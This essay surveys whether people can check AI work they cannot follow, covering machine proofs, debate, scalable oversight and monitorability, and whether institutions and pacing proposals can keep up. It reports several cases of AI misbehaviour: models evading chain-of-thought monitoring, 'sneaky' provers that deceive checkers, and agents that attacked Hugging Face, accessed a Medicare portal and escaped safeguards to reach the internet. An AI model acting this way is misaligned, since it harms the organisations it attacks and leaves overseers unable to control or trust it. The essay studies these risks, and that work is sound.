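Mathematicians relied on proofs they didn't fully understand long before AI wrote any. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* reported in 2019 that Buzzard believes no one, alive or dead, knows every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People accept the proof because respected experts do. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the tightest possible. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales then spent more than a decade on a version that a computer could check. The Riemann proof arrived in a form that a computer could check, and checking it took a day.

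Checking a proof by machine can also help people understand it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, publicly asked for help verifying one of his own proofs in Lean because he had doubts about it. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he thought the theorem might be his most important. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the proof with minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze described the proof as a thick jungle that Lean had helped people find their way through.

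A theorem can be useful even if nobody understands its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller designed a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the test is guaranteed to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. If Alpöge's proof is correct, Miller's test is now fully reliable, and a programmer can use it without reading the Lean code. Many other results in number theory that depend on the hypothesis would also become certain.

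But people wanted more than that from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Someone who knows only that the hypothesis is true can't use that dictionary. Park writes, "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." A machine can supply a proof, but people develop understanding through years of training, and they need it to notice when someone has proved the wrong theorem.

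Klainerman also values understanding above proof, in people's work as well as AI's. His own proof that certain black holes are stable fills well over two thousand pages, and he says he can think of no more important goal than a shorter one that reveals how it works. He would be happy for AI to finish technical arguments so that he could look for the concepts behind them. He objects to OpenAI's October release because it presented hundreds of results at once with little explanation of their ideas, which left everybody else to work them out. If each manuscript took one expert a month to digest, 722 manuscripts would take sixty years of work.

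The burden falls more heavily on some mathematicians than on others. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields Medallist, said that the release had "annihilated" his field of research. Doctoral students usually learn to do research by extending other people's results, and AI can now do much of that work for them. Klainerman worries that students could obtain theorems without developing the independence their training is supposed to give them. In that case, fewer people would be able to explain the growing number of machine proofs.

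Jacob Tsimerman calls mathematics a closed system and expects AI to produce new conjectures and definitions, as well as proofs, within a few years. Klainerman replies that it looks closed only to someone who thinks its purpose is to settle famous problems. Physics and other sciences keep giving mathematicians new questions, and answering those can require new concepts.

The Riemann proof, which came after Klainerman's essay, gives some support to both Tsimerman and Klainerman. It is a far greater achievement than the essay would have led people to expect so soon. But Riemann had asked the question 167 years earlier, and Alpöge chose the general approach, adapting an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used in a simpler setting in 1969. Stepanov's argument needed a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed a chain of transformations as a substitute, and Claude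 worked out how long the chain had to be. By Alpöge's own account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Tsimerman and Klainerman disagree about whether it could also have chosen the approach.

### What other fields lack

Games and mathematics both have exact rules that a computer can apply easily. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing itself because the rules determined who had won each game. An AI that writes Lean can try a million proofs and keep the one that works. This is partly why machines overtook people early in these fields, and it also lets people trust results they haven't understood. De Moura recalls that Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help with his five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Within months, AI had completed the Lean proof in 11 days.

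No proof-checking program can verify that a new cancer drug works. The only way to find out is to give it to patients and wait, and the result may still be ambiguous. Two judges who agree on every fact about a burglary may reasonably choose different sentences, and no rule settles which is right. A machine's advice in such cases might be better than any person's, but nobody could show this by running a checker for 28 minutes.

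People in games and mathematics can also take their time. A player who chooses a bad opening loses only one game, and a theorem that nobody understands now will still be true in 20 years. Grandmasters can study AlphaZero's moves for years, and number theorists can spend the next decade working on the Riemann hypothesis. But a central bank that receives a machine's forecast of a financial crisis may have only a few days to decide how to respond.

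## Can people check work they cannot follow?

A central bank that can't follow a machine's forecast may still be able to check parts of it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose you want to write 8,633 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. If you try dividing it by each prime number in turn, you will succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. If a machine gives you 89 and 97, you can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the machine found them.

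The gap widens as the numbers get longer. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from their product within a human lifetime. Computer scientists call problems NP if a computer can check their solutions quickly, and most believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check.

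Many answers, like the chess program's checkmate with its 177,147 lines of play, offer nothing so easy to check.

### Questioning a stronger mind

In the 1980s computer scientists found that questions can sometimes replace a long written proof. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So after 20 correct answers he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

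In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can ask random questions to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

Shamir's theorem assumes an exactly stated problem and a verifier that never makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person who questions a single AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Suppose the colour-blind man loses track in one round out of ten and gives his friend the benefit of the doubt each time. A false claim then passes each round 55% of the time and survives all 20 about once in 156,000 attempts. The chance is still small because his lapses are random. More rounds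 would not help if a mirror behind him showed her every swap, because she could then answer correctly every time even if her claim were false.

### Debate

Scalable oversight applies similar ideas to AI. Its best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018):

1. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to the same question.
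2. They take turns to argue, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes.
3. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, because it is harder to tell a lie that survives an expert opponent than to expose one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge might have to read. Suppose that two systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a calculation with s simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values of 0 or 1. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and checks whether its result follows from its two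 inputs. This takes at most

log₂ s + 3

bits of reading, where log₂ s bits identify the step and the other three are its result and inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, that makes 23 bits. Bob gains nothing from a false accusation, since the judge will see that the step is correct. By comparison, someone who checked a thousand of the million steps at random would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a single mistake.

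The method needs an exact rule for every step and an opponent who can find the mistake. In a long informal argument, Bob might see that the conclusion is false but not where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They have designed forms of debate to deal with it, but so far this work is mostly theoretical.

### Do judges get better answers?

Irving and his co-authors first tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 89% of the time with pixels chosen by two debaters.

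In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one.

Khan's debaters could quote the story, so the judges may have benefited mainly from seeing the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate helps less when the judge can read the text too. Someone without time to read a million documents is in much the same position as Khan's judges, so his result suggests that debate can help people check work when there is too much to read. It is weaker evidence that debate helps when a judge can read the arguments but not understand them.

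*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without giving the debaters any hidden text. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

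Guessing would score 50%, so the debate group started badly, and part of its gain may only reflect bad luck at the start. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Debate doesn't help every judge. Elasky and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. A single critique provided most of the benefit. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after receiving a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish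 a rule, but people could easily make the same mistake of accepting an objection without checking it.

Companies might also use debate to train new systems, but a system could then learn to win its judge's approval instead of being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When there was no critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic that learned to argue against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up.

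Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy lasted, because outside fields like mathematics there is often no answer key to show when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to 150 words to keep the contest balanced, which left it less room to explain subtle errors.

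### Splitting up the work

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise entire novels by summarising short sections, then summarising those summaries, until a single summary covered the book. People could compare each summary with the short text it came from, so nobody had to read the novel.

Other methods hand some of the judging to machines. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems evaluate work under the supervision of other AI systems, in a hierarchy that ultimately depends on human judgment. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas ordinary training may score only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and open-ended work often has no steps that can be marked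 right or wrong. Even in mathematics, numbering the steps isn't enough. When Kenton and colleagues had a model do this without a critic, its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell rapidly.

Some mistakes don't show up when each part is checked separately. A summary of chapter 2 might reasonably leave out a locked drawer, and nobody comparing the two would object. But if the murder weapon turns up in that drawer in chapter 30, the summary of the whole book won't make sense.

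### Writing for a weaker reader

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this by training models against each other on school mathematics problems:

1. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
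3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they got better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So the method makes honest work easier to check, but it also produces a model that is better at deceiving people.

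A model trained to write for a weak reader solves fewer problems than one trained only to be right, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes how to avoid this loss by leaving the solver alone and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions. This didn't reduce accuracy in the experiments, but nobody has yet measured how much the translations help human readers.

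### When the gap in ability grows

The models in most of these experiments are only moderately better than their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens when the gap is larger. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They gave each model a separate chess-style rating for each role and fitted lines relating those ratings to general ability. They then used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger overall than the overseer. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to average 0.09 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

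| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. The estimates already account for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, and a superintelligence might be far more than 400 points ahead of any person.

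These percentages are extrapolations from simplified games in which Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive. The results also depended heavily on the design of the task. In debate, greater capability helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer.

### Where checking fails

Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the judges were right. If two systems instead debated whether a town should close its village school, they might expose false figures about the cost, but the debate wouldn't settle how much a long bus ride matters to a six-year-old. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether debate still helps when nobody can verify the answer. They expect it to be much harder in such cases to tell sound arguments from flattering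 or merely plausible ones.

Other answers are right or wrong, but nobody finds out for years. A city might build defences against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year. There is a 74% chance that no such flood will come in the first 30 years, so a bad design could go unnoticed all that time.

When nobody can check a result in time, people can at least look at how the machine reached it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. But according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evaded this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. Pachocki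 and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, though they describe their measures as imperfect proxies.

Work can also pass a check when its goal is wrong. Suppose a hospital asks a machine to schedule operations so that the average wait is as short as possible, and the machine proves that no other schedule does better. The proof may be flawless, but the schedule puts the quickest operations first, so the patients who need the longest ones always go last. Park recommends that AI systems state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check, but he concedes that a proof can be valid even when the objective is wrong.

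Judges can be persuaded of false claims, and adding more judges may not help, because it doesn't remove a weakness they all share. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three AI judges, all copies of one model, that discussed each debate before giving a verdict. A judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models did better, most clearly when they had seven members.

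### Which limits does checking relieve?

Checking helps most when the problem is that there is too much work for a person to read. If the work consists of recorded steps with exact rules, as software and engineering calculations do, an opponent who looks for errors can narrow a million steps to the one that a person needs to see. Debate can also help people deal with more documents than they could read, if the debaters quote the documents and the judge can confirm the quotations.

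People can use a result they do not understand if they can check it. A chemist can measure whether a machine's new catalyst speeds up a reaction, even if nobody can follow the theory behind it. This works only when people can state what they want and test whether they got it. If a machine recommended a new constitution for reasons no one could grasp, people would have no similar measurement to make.

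Checking helps least with the limit of pace. The debates that Carro and colleagues used had at most 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read at an average speed. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours could judge at most 192 debates of that length. A computer can test software much faster than that without waiting for a person, but it can't shorten a ten-year drug trial.

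## Can institutions keep pace?

A drug trial takes years because it takes that long to see whether patients get better. Courts and parliaments are slow for other reasons. A judge has to hear both sides, and a minister has to win a vote, write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army is cutting down his forest.

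The worry is older than modern AI. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler described the stress and disorientation that people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. He wrote that people spent about 650 of those lifetimes in caves, and that nearly all the goods in use in 1970 dated from the 800th.

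Toffler's medical evidence was thin. The psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had scored events such as marriage, moving house and bereavement by how much adjustment each required, and found that people with high scores were more likely to fall ill. But when Rahe tested the scale on more than 2,000 sailors, the correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores explained less than 2% of the variation in illness. Toffler's timing was also unlucky. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3% a year since the late 1940s, but for two decades from 1973 it grew about half as fast.

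### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask readers to imagine all the science and technology they would expect by 2125 if progress continued at the last century's rate, and then to imagine all of it arriving in ten years.

A century of change compressed into a decade would be hard to govern. The bombing of Hiroshima came six years and eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. At ten times the speed, it would have come after eight months. Americans elected a president 25 times between 1925 and 2025, but if that century's events had happened within a decade, they would have voted only two or three times.

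Moorhouse and MacAskill base their forecast on the amount of research AI could do. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, AI's "cognitive labour" grows more than twentyfold a year. At half that rate on a logarithmic scale, it would still grow about 4.5-fold a year and increase a millionfold in just over nine years. They expect very rapid technological change even if AI never improves itself and companies soon stop adding computing power.

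A million times as much research labour wouldn't produce a million times as many results. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days, but testing it and getting it authorised in the United States took another eleven months. A machine that did the design work instantly would have saved two days. This makes a century of progress in a decade more plausible for software than for medicine.

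Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people can't always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems. For example, a rule about who may command an army of robots has to exist before anyone has such an army.

### Losing influence gradually

Institutions could also fail people without any sudden rush. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever seized power:

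1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people in these roles, one after another.
3. Organisations that keep people in the roles lose out to those that replace them.
4. The organisations that survive need people less, so they have less reason to serve them.

States that live on oil revenue give some support to the argument. Their rulers don't depend much on taxes, and many of them pay little attention to what citizens want. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a democracy with strong institutions before anyone found oil there. If so, the institutions people set up before they lose their economic importance matter a great deal.

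Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. They do little paid work, but democratic governments treat them rather well because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that votes have less power when AI systems write most of what voters read and a government could ignore an election without needing soldiers who might refuse its orders. This is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen. If it did happen, there might be no single moment when people realized they should object.

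### Why invention may not set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that forecasts of rapid upheaval confuse inventing a technology with using it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages:

1. Researchers invent better methods, such as a more capable language model.
2. Companies turn the methods into products.
3. People and firms start using the products.
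4. Organisations rearrange their work, and society changes its laws and habits, to make full use of them.

Only the first stage moves at the speed of AI research. The others depend on people learning, negotiating and rebuilding, which takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outsiders tested the program, it missed two-thirds of cases. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

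Electricity fits their account well. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, usually in a new building.

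AI is spreading among American firms more slowly than the news might suggest. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant percentage rate. If AI follows this pattern, half of American firms will use it by about the end of 2029 and 90% by about the autumn of 2035. That is roughly two and a half times as fast as electric motors spread between 1900 and 1920, though the AI figures measure share of firms and the motor figures measure share of power.

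The survey also counts a firm that uses AI to polish its emails the same as one that uses it to run its warehouse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. But a few very large firms could change the economy even if most small ones did nothing.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy as a whole, but their argument has two gaps. AI companies can use a new model in their own research before it spreads through the economy. A technology can also harm people who haven't adopted it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not deployed them.

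Sam Altman expects institutions and people to cope even if progress is much faster. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already started but that people would experience it in manageable steps. He argued that people soon treat each wonder as routine and then come to expect it, and that an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it.

Altman is probably right that people get used to things quickly. In 2026 few people are amazed that a computer can hold a conversation. But that doesn't mean they have responded to it well. A teacher can be used to essays written by AI and still have no reliable way to mark them.

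### Signs of strain

Programmers took up AI early, so software is a good place to look for institutions falling behind. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may have been useless, and some was presumably waiting for a person to review it. Automatic tests don't remove the need for that review, since METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed such tests.

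A small increase in work can be enough to overwhelm reviewers. Suppose that reports reach an office at random, at an average of λ a day, and that its staff can deal with an average of μ a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a report's arrival to its answer is

1 / (μ − λ)

days. If the staff can deal with ten reports a day, the model gives:

| Reports arriving each day | Average time to an answer |
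|---|---|
| 8 | half a day |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | grows without limit |

An increase of 10%, from 9 reports to 9.9, makes the wait ten times as long, so an office can seem to be coping until shortly before it fails.

Scientific conferences have been close to this point for some time. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it needed more than 20,000 reviewers. The people who submit papers can also review them, so capacity grows with demand, but the new reviewers are less experienced, and many reviewers get help from AI. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large conference. Such detectors make mistakes, but even if the true share were half that, AI would have written thousands of reviews.

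Small organisations have fewer ways to cope. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 he stopped paying people who reported security flaws in it, because so many of the reports were AI-generated rubbish. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports sent in 2025 described a real flaw. The problem was volume, since each report was short enough for a volunteer to understand. Ending the payments reduced the incentive to send reports, but presumably also put off some people who had found real flaws.

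Legislators have had trouble timing AI regulation. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, while the law was still being negotiated, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Commission cited a lack of technical standards as a reason for the delay, which companies had also lobbied for.

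### How long before anyone notices?

Institutions can't respond to an AI incident until they learn of it, which can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. The time horizons of AI systems have been doubling about every four months, so those of the best systems probably went through most of a doubling before the government found out.

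Other incidents became known sooner, but still too late for anyone to intervene. Agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April.

The companies had records of what their agents had done, but apparently nobody read the right ones in time. Slow parliaments had little to do with these delays. A law requiring companies to report incidents within a day would not have helped the Australian government in June or July, because OpenAI didn't yet know there was anything to report.

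Institutions can move quickly once everyone agrees there is an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2 trillion (approximately) relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But in that case people could see hospitals filling up. If AI systems were slowly becoming impossible to control, voters might notice only that products were improving.

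### Proposals to slow AI down

If institutions can't speed up enough, people could try to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project calls this "pacing the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, it uses the term to mean moderating when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified capability level.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of AI development. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

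In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe what such tools might be. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

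Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research staff could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one set of tests, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing one figure by the other gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that models as good as top researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

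They also calculate that progress could become ten times as fast about a year and a half after AI takes over all the research, so a year's progress would take five weeks. The underlying estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid growth in computing power over the same period may have inflated the estimates.

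Because the evidence is uncertain and governments are slow, they want governments to prepare measures in advance and use them if the evidence gets stronger. They list three priorities:

- *Find out what is happening inside AI companies.* Companies could report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems improve. Independent evaluators could test new systems before staff use them, since most of the change could happen before the public sees a product.
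- *Be able to control the pace.* Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, require some systems to run on networks with no outside connection, and work with data centres on ways to pause particular research. They could also develop methods for checking whether other countries are keeping to an agreement.
- *Prepare for the effects.* Governments could write emergency plans, use AI to speed up their own work, and strengthen defences against misuse.

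The third priority matters because AI doesn't speed up attack and defence equally. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might help people design both. But a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, where both sides work with software, defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

They also see a danger in their own proposals, because a government that could slow AI research might use that power against every company except the one it favoured.

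### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei went further in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was starting to help build its successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted far outside their task. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that he believed even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

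*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but their agreement was limited. Dario Amodei's three steps were for companies to let in independent evaluators, for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and for governments to coordinate internationally, including with China. Altman promised to take the first step, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

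On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and publish serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed auditors test models, and officials can block dangerous ones.
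3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
4. A much more capable model has to wait about 60 to 90 days before it can help improve its successor, and officials can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching safety standards, or officials can stop their training or use.

The fourth principle would impose a minimum on what Ord calls the generation time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, there could be at most four to six generations a year, which rules out the infinitely many generations of a mathematical singularity. The wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is. A company might also avoid it by making many small improvements, unless officials counted them together.

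Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it can use a new model for safety research but not to improve future models' capabilities. That would still allow up to 26 generations a year. People have also needed longer than 14 days to investigate AI. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic just to estimate how much AI was speeding up progress there, and OpenAI took about two months to learn of the Medicare incident. A 90-day wait would leave time for one investigation like METR's if it started promptly, but a 60-day wait would not.

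Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) weren't good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

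Six weeks may help engineers fix known weaknesses, but it is almost no time for legislators. The EU's recent postponement alone lasted sixteen months.

### Why some refuse to slow down

Zvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve if nobody intervenes. Someone who thinks AI will take decades to spread anyway has little reason to accept the downsides of a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for instance by improving computer security. They worry that restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

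Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would otherwise lead to a cure for malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, then delaying the cure by a year would mean about that many more deaths. But slowing AI by a year would not always slow medicine by a year. If the drug trials would take ten years anyway, speeding up the trials might save more lives than speeding up AI.

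Others suspect the companies' motives. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger calls it convenient for a company to ask competitors to pause while it has billions of dollars coming in. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching this debate. The critics have interests too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown.

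These suspicions may be justified, but a proposed rule that helps Anthropic could still make everyone safer. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would apply to Anthropic as strictly as to other companies. Amodei's essay lets regulators decide which companies the rule would cover.

In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei focuses on controlling AI and ignores how to control the officials who could shut it down. Chan and colleagues share part of this worry. Courts and elections limit officials, but slowly, so a company that officials had stopped unfairly might win its case long after its rivals had overtaken it.

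Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law could remove the problem, but Amodei says passing laws takes time while AI advances quickly.

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and that this encourages others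 to race.

### What companies have done so far

OpenAI showed in September that a company can pause work on its most capable models. It suspended their training and evaluation after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out.

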